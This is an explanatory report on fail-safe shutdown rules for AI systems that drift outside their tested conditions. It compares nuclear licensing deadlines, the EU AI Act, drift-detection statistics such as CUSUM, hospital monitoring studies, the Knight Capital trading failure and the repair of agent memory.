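# Fail-safe shutdown requirements for AI systems that cannot be restored to their tested parameters

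## The rule: restore the system or shut it down

Under a fail-safe shutdown requirement, the operator of an AI system must shut it down if it goes outside the limits within which its developers tested it and nobody can bring it back. European law refers to such shutdowns, engineers of autonomous vehicles and robots plan for them, and in 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom took up bills on the power to order them. US nuclear regulation has contained a version of this rule since the late 1960s, in more exact terms than anything yet written for AI.

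The rule is that if a system leaves its tested parameters and its operator does not restore it within a set time, the operator must stop it in a safe state. "Tested parameters" are the inputs, conditions, configuration and performance levels for which testing gave evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A departure is any state in which the system, its inputs or its surroundings are outside those parameters, and a gradual departure is called drift. Restoration means bringing the system back within the parameters, with evidence that it is there.

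The rule has to specify the system's limits, how a departure from them is detected, what counts as successful restoration and how long it may take, who or what stops the system and by what means, and the safe state in which the system ends up. A gap in any of these can make the rule fail. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot detect when it has left its limits, because nobody has decided whether sleet falls within them. A more precise limit would not help if the robot could not sense that it had crossed it, or sensed this several minutes late.

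If restoration has no test and no deadline, an operator can run a faulty system for months with a repair always under way. Termination can fail even when the departure from tested parameters is obvious. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises the boundary but finds no operator free to take over, so continuing alone becomes the safest option left. They also give the example of a drone that a storm has blown out to sea, where landing may no longer be the right safe state. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining safe system response to changes*, a guidance page from the same York group, describes handing control back to an operator as the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others. The page's practical guidance section contains only the words "To be determined".

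### What the tests are for

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers also call the weights "parameters", but the "tested parameters" in the shutdown rule are the conditions of use. Running a trained model on new inputs is called inference. When an operator shuts a model down, inference stops but the weights stay in storage, so anyone with the file and suitable computers can start the model again.

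An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's databases. It chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, with little or no human direction in between. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "AI system" for machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs and that may continue to adapt after deployment. A system that adapts can leave its tested parameters even if the world around it does not change.

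Engineers can test a pressure valve against a specification that states the pressure at which it must open. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a model that has to recognise pedestrians, because nobody can list in advance everything a pedestrian might look like. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) treats this as central to the safety problem, since autonomous systems pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. An autonomous car has to do this itself, and its developers have no complete list of correct choices to check it against.

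Developers can test a system in only a sample of the conditions it may face. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives an example from self-driving vehicles. A developer who had tested a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry should not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes, because road layouts vary too much for the results to carry over. The vehicle might drive well in Milton Keynes, but the developer lacks evidence that it will, and the shutdown rule treats that lack as sufficient reason to stop. The rule's main drawback is that it will sometimes halt a system that was working.

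### The rule in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*), which requires every operating licence to include technical specifications, the operating limits for that particular plant. These limits form Appendix A of the licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*) and come from the plant's safety analysis. In the simplest case, described in an NRC training text, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the technical specification sets the limit at the same figure.

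The regulation distinguishes between safety limits and limiting conditions for operation. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission gives permission. Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest levels of equipment capability or performance at which the plant can run safely. When a reactor no longer meets one, the licensee must either shut it down or follow a "remedial action" that the technical specifications allow until the plant meets the condition again. Shutdown is thus the default, and the regulator has approved the terms of any exception before anything goes wrong.

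The hours stand in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a model text from 2021 that binds no one until a plant's own licence adopts its terms. Specification 3.5.2 deals with the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor core with water if the normal coolant escapes. The plant must have two working trains, meaning two separate sets of pumps and valves, each able to do the job. The deadlines depend on how much cooling is left after a fault:

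| | At least one full train's flow remains | Less than one full train's flow remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for repair | 72 hours | None; shutdown must begin within 1 hour |
| Hot standby by | Hour 78 | Hour 7 |
| Hot shutdown by | Hour 84 | Hour 13 |

In hot standby the chain reaction no longer sustains itself, but the coolant is still at about 350°F or more. In hot shutdown the coolant is between roughly 200°F and 350°F. If the crew repairs the train at hour 75, after the shutdown has begun, it may cancel the shutdown. The right-hand column comes from specification 3.0.3, a catch-all clause. The clause also applies whenever a plant does not meet a limiting condition and the specifications give no remedial action, so a situation the drafters did not foresee ends in a shutdown.

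This example contains all five parts of the rule. The limit is two operable trains. Detection relies on scheduled tests. In the model text, for example, the crew checks valve positions every 31 days and tests the pumps' automatic start about every 18 months. Restoration means making a train operable again, and a train counts as operable only if it can perform its safety function and its power supply, controls and cooling can perform theirs. The table gives the terms of termination. The safe state is hot shutdown because the specifications no longer require two trains in that state.

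The deadline and the safe state depend on the fault. The same plants keep tanks of borated water, called accumulators, ready to discharge into the core, and the boron concentration has to stay between about 1,900 and 2,100 parts per million. If one tank drifts out of that range, the crew has 72 hours to correct it, but only 24 hours if the tank is out of action for any other reason. If the crew misses the deadline, it must bring the plant to hot standby within 6 hours and reduce coolant pressure to no more than about 1,000 pounds per square inch within 12.

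The clock normally starts when a senior operator determines that the plant no longer meets the condition, so an unnoticed fault does not start it. Scheduled tests are meant to catch such faults, and the NRC treats a missed test as a failure to meet the limiting condition. The crew has a grace period of at least 24 hours to run the missed test, but only if it has reason to expect a pass. Missing evidence therefore counts as a departure, as it would for the vehicle in Milton Keynes.

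The drafters also point out a loophole. When several conditions overlap, each with its own deadline, a plant could alternate between them and run indefinitely without ever meeting the operating limit. The model text therefore requires the operator to cap the total time the plant can run this way. An AI operator who tracks several performance measures could end up in the same position by repairing one while another slips.

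The nuclear time limits are harder to apply to AI, because no one has comparable failure data for most AI systems. According to the NRC's *Item B-61*, the permitted outage times for emergency cooling equipment were at first based mainly on engineering judgment. Studies reported in 1979 then found that testing, maintenance and permitted outages accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of these systems' total unavailability. Plants with an approved programme can now calculate some permitted outage times from risk, up to 30 days.

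In a 1980 letter to licensees, the NRC explained that limiting conditions exist largely to preserve redundancy, so that no single failure disables a safety system. During the 72 hours allowed for a repair, a plant still has a working train to protect the public. A model that has left its tested parameters often has no equivalent backup, so the closer comparison is the right-hand column of the table, which allows no time for repair. An AI operator who wants three days for repairs would have to show what protects the public in the meantime.

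These rules may change. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that would make requirements throughout a plant's life more flexible and tie them more closely to calculated risk.

### Recital 75 of the EU AI Act

The nearest European wording for AI is in the AI Act's *Recital 75*, which concerns the technical robustness of high-risk AI systems. Developers should prevent or minimise harmful behaviour, and their solutions may include "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)". These mechanisms are for use in "the presence of certain anomalies" or "when operation takes place outside certain predetermined ...". The recital covers harm to fundamental rights, for example through wrong or biased outputs, as well as to physical safety, so it is relevant both to a system that screens job applicants and to one that steers a vehicle.

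The recital is much less detailed than specification 3.5.2. It refers to boundaries set in advance but does not specify who sets them or on what evidence. It only implies detection, does not mention restoration or a time limit, and describes the safe state only with the word "safely". The mechanisms are also just an example of what a developer may do ("may include for instance"), and a recital explains a law without creating duties; the binding duty of robustness is in Article 15. However, the Act covers everything from medical software to recruitment tools, and no single number of hours could suit them all, whereas a nuclear regulator writes for a few reactor designs that it knows in detail.

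Voluntary guidance from Hawkins and colleagues partly fills the gap, at least for autonomous machines. Under it, a developer has to show that the system recognises the boundary of its operating conditions, crosses it safely in both directions, and follows a "minimum risk strategy" while outside. Often the best strategy is to return within the boundary, so a submersible that has sunk too deep should rise. A car cannot change extreme weather, so its developers need another plan. Hawkins and colleagues write that time spent operating autonomously outside the boundary should be limited or transient, but they give no figure, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

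### Shutdown, pause, rollback, recall and retirement

People loosely use several other words to mean shutdown, and a rule that confuses them will give the wrong result. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help read chest scans, and after a software update the model starts to miss small tumours. Reloading the previous version is a rollback, which is a form of restoration. The service continues, and no shutdown is necessary if the old version performs as it did in testing. A rollback would not help if the cause were a new scanner that produced different images, because the old version was never tested on those images either.

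If the staff hold the queue for an hour while someone looks into the problem, that is a pause, and whoever called it can end it without proving anything. (In debates on AI policy, "pause" usually means a halt to training new models, which leaves the existing ones running.) A shutdown under the rule takes the model out of service. Doctors then read the scans unaided, and the model can return only if there is evidence that it is within its tested parameters again. Who judges that evidence is a separate choice. A reactor's licensee can generally establish for itself that the plant again meets a limiting condition it had failed, but only the Commission can allow a restart after the reactor has exceeded a safety limit.

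A product recall responds to a defect in a product and applies to every customer who has it. If the model's maker withdraws the faulty version from all hospitals, some will lose a system that has shown no problems with their own patients. A shutdown at one hospital does not protect patients at the others.

Retirement is permanent. When a reactor is decommissioned, the licensee still has technical specifications under a separate paragraph of 10 CFR 50.36, including safety limits and surveillance, which are worked out case by case. For a retired AI model, the remaining hazard is the stored weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model again.

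## Tested limits and how a departure is detected

A developer can set tested limits on the conditions a system works in, the inputs it receives, its measured performance, the actions it may take and the software it runs. An operator can check some of these limits every second, but may discover a breach of others only weeks later, when someone learns the correct answers.

### Five kinds of limit

Limits on operating conditions are most detailed for driverless vehicles, whose engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* defines this as the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function, including restrictions on place, time of day, surroundings and type of road. Under the original text, which the Commission has since amended, the manufacturer must set these limits,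 and the vehicle must detect rain, snow, fog, light levels and lane markings, among other things, and detect when a required condition no longer holds. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving its domain, because a car that detects thick fog only after driving into it is already travelling at speed outside its limits.

The definition covers the conditions a vehicle is designed for, which may be broader than those it has been tested in. A manufacturer could design a car for snow without ever testing it in snow. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* addresses this gap by requiring developers to demonstrate safety within the conditions they have defined. If they cannot, they may have to restrict those conditions further.

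A limit on inputs mostly concerns their mix. If developers tested a hospital model on patients with an average age of 68, one 25-year-old patient is hardly a departure, but a ward full of them is. The operator can observe the mix while the system runs, but only after enough inputs have arrived to compare with the test data.

Measured performance is harder to observe. A limit might require a model to find at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a set of scans, and nobody can calculate that percentage without knowing which patients had tumours. Some rules set no numerical limits. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service but set no quantitative performance thresholds, according to the law firm Sidley's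 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and an operator learns of a breach only when a collision happens.

Limits on a system's actions are the easiest to monitor. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a driverless vehicle meant for standing or unbelted passengers must generally keep its combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 metres per second squared, with exceptions allowed in situations such as emergencies. An accelerometer can detect a breach immediately, whatever its cause.

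The last kind of limit is the software configuration. The same regulation requires an identification number for the approved driving software, and the vehicle must log the software version with every recorded event. An operator can read a version number at any time, but that number has to cover more than the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists other things that can change what the user sees, including the code that prepares the data, the thresholds and the software libraries. If one of these changes, a hospital could get different results from the same model it tested.

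### Changes in the inputs, the answers and the system

Statisticians describe the data a model handles as pairs of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The probability of a pair is P(*x*), how common the input is, times P(*y* given *x*), how likely that answer is for that input. Either factor can change on its own, and so can the model.

If a hospital buys a new scanner, P(*x*) changes because the images look different. If the hospital updates its software, the system changes. A vaccine can change P(*y* given *x*). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccination began. Once most patients had been vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk. If the model has no record of who is vaccinated, a patient from 2020 and one from 2022 can have identical data but different chances of dying.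 Engineers usually call this concept drift, but the article discusses the example under "data shift", and usage varies widely.

A monitor cannot detect concept drift without the correct answers. In concept drift, the correct answers change but the proportions of the inputs do not. The model still turns inputs into outputs in the same way, so the proportions of the outputs stay the same too. Every statistic a monitor could calculate from inputs and outputs therefore behaves as it did in testing. Better mathematics cannot solve this, because the inputs and outputs contain no information about the change.

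The correct answers needed to check an AI system's outputs often arrive late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. If the patient survives, the correct answer isn't known until the two weeks have passed. They considered it impractical to wait for performance to fall before updating such a model. Other answers never arrive unless someone does extra checks. If AI reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, the usual audits of disagreements between readers are no longer possible. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. Such an audit can be slow to reveal a change. If the true error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent and radiologists re-read 100 images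 a week, they should expect one extra error a week, which is easy to mistake for bad luck.

### Comparing new data with test data

An operator who lacks the correct answers can still check whether the inputs or outputs resemble those seen in testing. The simplest methods measure a distance between a recent batch and a reference set. One of these, the population stability index (PSI), is common in credit scoring. An analyst sorts the values of one feature, such as age, into bins. If a share *q* of the reference data and a share *p* of the new data fall into a bin, the bin contributes (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*), and the index is the sum over all bins. By convention, a total above 0.2 raises an alarm.

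A two-sample test estimates how often two batches from the same source would differ by chance at least as much as the observed batches do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distribution curves for a single feature. Maximum mean discrepancy handles many features together by comparing how similar records are within each batch with how similar they are across the two.

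Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often such methods raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public data set of about 30,000 people's incomes and personal details. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. This is mostly because 50 records split across ten bins average only five per bin, and chance alone then produces an average PSI of about 0.18, just under the threshold, for every feature the operator monitors.

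The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and it caught up to 90 per cent of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. Maximum mean discrepancy had a similarly low false-alarm rate, but under its default settings it missed nearly all the real shifts, so a low false-alarm rate is not evidence that a detector works. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for running many tests at once, substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it and so do not support using it.

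*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection on real X-rays, as in simulations, depended heavily on the number of images. A clinic that takes ten scans a day needs 20 days to collect a batch of 200, so a shutdown rule that depends on such a batch cannot have a deadline measured in hours.

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a single image lies from the images used in testing. A monitor flags the image if the distance is too great, and an operator can then withhold it from the model while the service keeps running. These scores suit odd individual cases, such as an X-ray taken at the wrong angle. A batch test is better for detecting a gradual change in which no single image looks unusual.

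Neither method shows whether a change does harm. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that methods that don't use correct answers can detect shifts that do not affect overall performance. In the X-ray experiments, performance alone was also a poor guide to whether the data had drifted. A shutdown rule that counts every statistical difference as a departure will stop many systems that work, while a rule that counts only a measured fall in performance cannot act until the correct answers are available.

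### The CUSUM rule

Small, lasting changes are easier to find by adding up evidence over time. Factories have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for this purpose. An operator takes a regular reading, such as the share of scans that a model marks as abnormal each hour, and expresses it as *x*ₜ, the number of standard deviations above the average found in testing. The running total starts at zero and follows the rule

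S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

with an alarm when S_t exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the total back towards zero while the readings are ordinary, and the maximum stops a run of low readings from building up credit against a later rise. A usual choice for *k* is half the shift that the operator wants to catch, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with simulated readings. The normal average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh reading, the average rises to about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the end of the series looks like this:

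| Check | Reading | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the fifth reading after the change. All five readings are less than two standard deviations above normal, so checking each one separately against the usual limit of three would not trigger an alarm.

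SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes tables of the average number of checks before such schemes raise an alarm. With these settings, the rule as written gives a false alarm about once in 931 checks. It detects only increases, so an operator who also wants to catch decreases has to run a mirror-image total beside it. The pair gives a false alarm about once in 465 checks and takes about 10 checks to catch a shift of one standard deviation. A simple limit of three standard deviations on each reading does worse on both counts, with a false alarm every 370 checks and an average of 44 checks to catch the same shift. It is slightly faster for very large shifts, so operators often run both.

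Operators can also make the rule more sensitive just after a restart, when a repair may not have worked. If they start both totals at half of *h* instead of zero, the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift falls from 10.4 checks to about 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 checks.

### False alarms across a thousand systems

At a rate of one false alarm in 465 checks, a system checked hourly gives a false alarm about every 19 days. An operator with 1,000 such systems makes 24,000 checks a day and gets about 52 false alarms. If every alarm stops a system automatically, the operator has about 52 unnecessary shutdowns a day. If a person spends an hour reviewing each alarm first, the operator has to employ six or seven people just to dismiss false alarms.

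Real departures are easily lost among false alarms. If each system leaves its tested parameters once a year, the fleet has fewer than three real departures a day, and only about one alarm in 20 is genuine. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, lists alarm fatigue among the reasons why human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective.

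A higher threshold *h* reduces the number of false alarms at the price of a delay. The first three rows below come from the SAS tables, for the two-sided version with *k* = 0.5, and the last from a standard approximation:

| h | Checks between false alarms | False alarms among 1,000 systems checked hourly | Checks to catch a shift of 1 standard deviation | Checks to catch a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
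| 4 | 168 | 143 a day | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 465 | 52 a day | 10 | 38 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 19 a day | 12 | 51 |
| 15 | about 10 million | fewer than 1 a year | about 30 | about 260 |

Each extra unit of *h* almost triples the interval between false alarms but adds only two checks to the time needed to catch a shift of one standard deviation. On these figures, an operator could nearly eliminate false alarms by accepting a delay of 30 hours instead of 10. That would be worthwhile for a model that sorts insurance claims. For a driverless car, even 10 hours is too long, so it needs direct limits on its conditions and actions. A higher *h* also makes smaller shifts much slower to catch. At *h* = 15, a shift of half a standard deviation would go unnoticed for about 11 days.

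Real systems will perform worse than the figures in the table. The calculation assumes that each reading is independent of the one before, that readings follow a normal distribution, and that testing established their average exactly. Hourly readings from a hospital violate the first assumption every winter weekend, when unusual patients arrive in runs. CUSUM works by adding up such runs, so an operator should set *h* from records of the system's own normal operation.

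Some newer methods limit the chance that a monitor ever gives a false alarm, however long it runs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses one called testing by betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at each step, bets that the model's error rate is above its limit. The odds are set so that, if the error rate is within the limit, the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the money ever grows to 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so setting the alarm at 20 units keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most 5 per cent. For 1,000 systems, that means no more than 50 false alarms on average over the life of the fleet, about as many as CUSUM with *h* = 5 gives in a day.

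*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test meant to detect only shifts that degrade performance excessively, so a harmless change in the inputs should not set it off. This is closer to what a shutdown rule needs, since an alarm may lead the operator to stop the model and retrain it. The test needs correct answers, or good estimates of them, and it can take longer to raise a true alarm.

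### Drift monitoring in hospitals

Medicine has some of the best recent evidence on these methods, although the two most detailed studies used old records instead of monitoring live care. Subasri and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. They compared a mortality model's outputs for new and earlier patients, using maximum mean discrepancy and a rolling 14-day window, without needing the patients' actual outcomes. The method detected shifts for younger patients, for patients who came from nursing homes or acute care, and for a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones. Moving a model in the other direction caused no shift.

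Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which helps diagnose heart attacks, with a much more sensitive version, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how many D-dimer and BNP tests (for blood clots and heart failure) they ordered. This did cause shifts, and the model's AUROC then fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. That is a large loss, because AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An engineer listing tested limits would probably have included a new type of test but might well have left out a change in doctors' ordering habits.

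Comparing data from the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift. Only the 14-day window showed one, in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The length of the window is therefore part of the limit, since an operator who averages over too long a period can miss a departure that lasts a few weeks.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They ran 898 past X-rays through the platform at one National Health Service trust in the UK and 564 at another, and results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

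For each type of finding, such as a suspected mass, the researchers used a form of CUSUM that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. They set it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report the finding. They chose each threshold by simulating 5,000 runs of a stable system, so that about 5 per cent of runs would give a false alarm. The first product gave three drift signals and the second gave one. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts they ran and accept that some signals may be due to chance. At 5 per cent each, 80 charts of a stable system would produce four false alarms on average.

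The platform also gave each image an out-of-distribution score and flagged 78 of the 898. Most of the flagged images had real faults, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of these same images' scores, so it was bound to flag a little under a tenth of them. The score found the worst images in the set, but the count of 78 doesn't show whether the set as a whole had drifted.

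Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the AI's output with, so they measured how often human readers accepted it in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70 per cent to a little over 80 per cent in their statistical model. Either the readers had learned when to rely on the AI or they had stopped checking it carefully, and the researchers could not tell which. If the readers had stopped checking carefully, a hospital that used agreement as a measure of accuracy would record better performance as supervision got worse.

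The second trust has no results for input quality or for drift in the AI's outputs, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers tried to extract it after that. Under a shutdown rule, an operator in that position could not show that the system had stayed within its tested parameters, even if it had.

### Models with no closed list of uses

All these methods compare a system with a reference that represents its intended use. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, has no fixed list of uses. It may draft a will for one person and explain a blood test to another, and its developer cannot predict which requests will be common next month. As with other AI systems, nobody can write a complete specification for it, and some of its inputs will be new every day. If every new kind of request counted as a departure, the model could never run, and if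 none did, the limit would have no effect.

Operators can partly avoid the problem by setting limits for each deployment. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model only to write discharge letters can test it on those letters, monitor their length, content and corrections, and treat a request for a drug dose as out of bounds. The hospital has a closed list of uses even though the developer does not. This approach does not help with a public chat assistant, which people use because it will attempt almost any task.

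For such an assistant, a developer could limit actions, whatever the topic. The assistant might be able to read a user's calendar but not send messages, or spend up to £50 without approval. Ordinary software outside the model can check each action before it happens, and engineers can test that software against an exact specification. Kroll and Berzins see promise in a similar approach, in which designers set bounds and show that any behaviour within them is safe, but they warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. A permitted action can still do harm, since an assistant allowed to send email can send a fraudulent one. Limits on actions also miss nearly everything that could go wrong with a system that only produces text, because writing is its only action.

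Developers could also set limits on capability scores, the results of standard tests of what a model can do. A limit might require that a model solve no more than a fifth of a set of hacking tasks, and a higher score would count as a departure. A score describes a version of the model and cannot be measured while the model answers a question. It can still work as a limit on configuration, because a new version, or the same version with new tools, is outside the tested parameters until someone has tested it. The main weakness is that a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model, and users with more time may find a capability that the tests missed.

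The third candidate is monitored behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request, how often a filter flags its answers or how often its tool calls fail. Testing supplies a normal rate for each, and a CUSUM chart can show when the rate changes. Of these limits, only this one covers what the model writes while it is running. But the rates also depend on the users. If a school term starts and millions of pupils ask for help with chemistry, the share of flagged answers may rise even though the model hasn't changed. An increase in rare harms, on the other hand, can go unnoticed. If one answer in a million is dangerous, doubling that rate makes no visible difference to the total. The monitor also has to be independent of the model it monitors, which is part of designing the shutdown path.

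Critics can object to any limit based on a model's behaviour because tests only sample that behaviour. If a model fails with probability *p* on each request, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That result is consistent with up to about 300 failures a day in a service that receives a million requests a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

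Even that calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests. The developer of a driverless shuttle can come close to this by driving the route for months, and drift detectors can then warn when the route no longer resembles the one tested. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of requests to sample. This problem matters much less for limits on actions and configuration, because blocking email or checking the software version does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. These limits are therefore better candidates for triggering automatic shutdown of a general-purpose model. Behaviour rates are too sensitive to changes among users to justify stopping a service before a person has looked at them, but they are the main evidence available while a text-only chat assistant is running.

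## When an attempt to restore the system has failed

After a monitor raises an alarm and a person confirms that the system has departed from its tested parameters, the operator will usually try to repair the system before stopping it. The attempt has failed if the repaired system fails its tests, or if the time limit runs out before it passes them.

### Methods of restoration

Rollback is meant for faults introduced by a recent change to the system. If the world has changed instead, the previous version will probably do worse than the current one, because its training data are older. For example, a hospital that reloaded its 2020 mortality model after COVID-19 vaccination began would be using a model trained on patients less like those it now treats.

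Recalibration corrects a model's outputs without changing the model itself. Suppose a mortality model predicts a 20 per cent risk of death for a certain type of patient. Vaccination cuts the risk to 5 per cent, and four in five of these patients are vaccinated, so their average risk is now 8 per cent. Engineers can rescale the output from 20 to 8, which makes it correct on average. But if the model's inputs don't include vaccination status, it will also predict 8 per cent for unvaccinated patients, whose risk is still 20 per cent, and doctors may send some of them home. Rescaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot fix a model that has started to rank patients wrongly.

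Retraining produces new weights and so a new system. The old test results do not apply to it, because retraining can improve a model's performance on one group of patients and worsen it on another. If the correct answers have changed, the developer also needs examples from after the change, and has to wait until their outcomes are known.

An operator can also withdraw the system from the affected cases and keep using it for the rest. This works only if the affected cases can be recognised. A hospital can exclude respiratory patients by not using a model on their ward, but a farm robot cannot avoid snow if it cannot distinguish snow from sleet. If the operator splits a failing model's results into 20 small patient groups, a few groups will probably look good by chance, so the operator should use new data to check which groups to keep.

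Handing control to a person replaces the system or adds a check to it, but does not repair it. It works only if the person is available, understands what the system was doing and has time to act. A radiologist can take over a queue of scans, but staff at one American broker found in 2012 that nobody can take over by hand from software that makes 1,500 trades a second.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its order router, SMARS, ran out of control for about 45 minutes. SMARS was conventional software rather than a trained model, but Knight's staff, like the operator of a faulty AI system, could either look for the fault while it ran or stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*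 (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. It still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer stop by itself, and Knight did not retest it.

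In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

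From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders carrying the flag then reached the eighth server and activated the old code. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

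Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2 million every second that morning, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and the incoming orders now activated it there too.

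This rollback failed because the old software had been harmless only while no orders used the flag. Staff could return the servers to their July state, but the new orders arriving on 1 August used the flag. The years without trouble did not show that the old version was safe, because Power Peg had not been running. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

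### Agents with stored memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that "fault removal is not state recovery". For example, suppose an AI agent that keeps notes from one session to the next wrongly records that a customer is vegetarian. By the time anyone notices, it may have planned a menu, ordered the food and written a second note summarising the customer's tastes. If the operator deletes only the first note, the second will still influence the agent.

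Wang and colleagues' method for repairing an agent's memory traces which notes, claims and actions depended on a faulty note. It keeps those with independent support, deactivates unsupported notes and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer. In 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct answer 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for the best rival, which used a language model to judge what needed repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent for the rival. One correct answer after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the system has been restored. Wang and colleagues also specified which notes were faulty, whereas an operator would have to find them.

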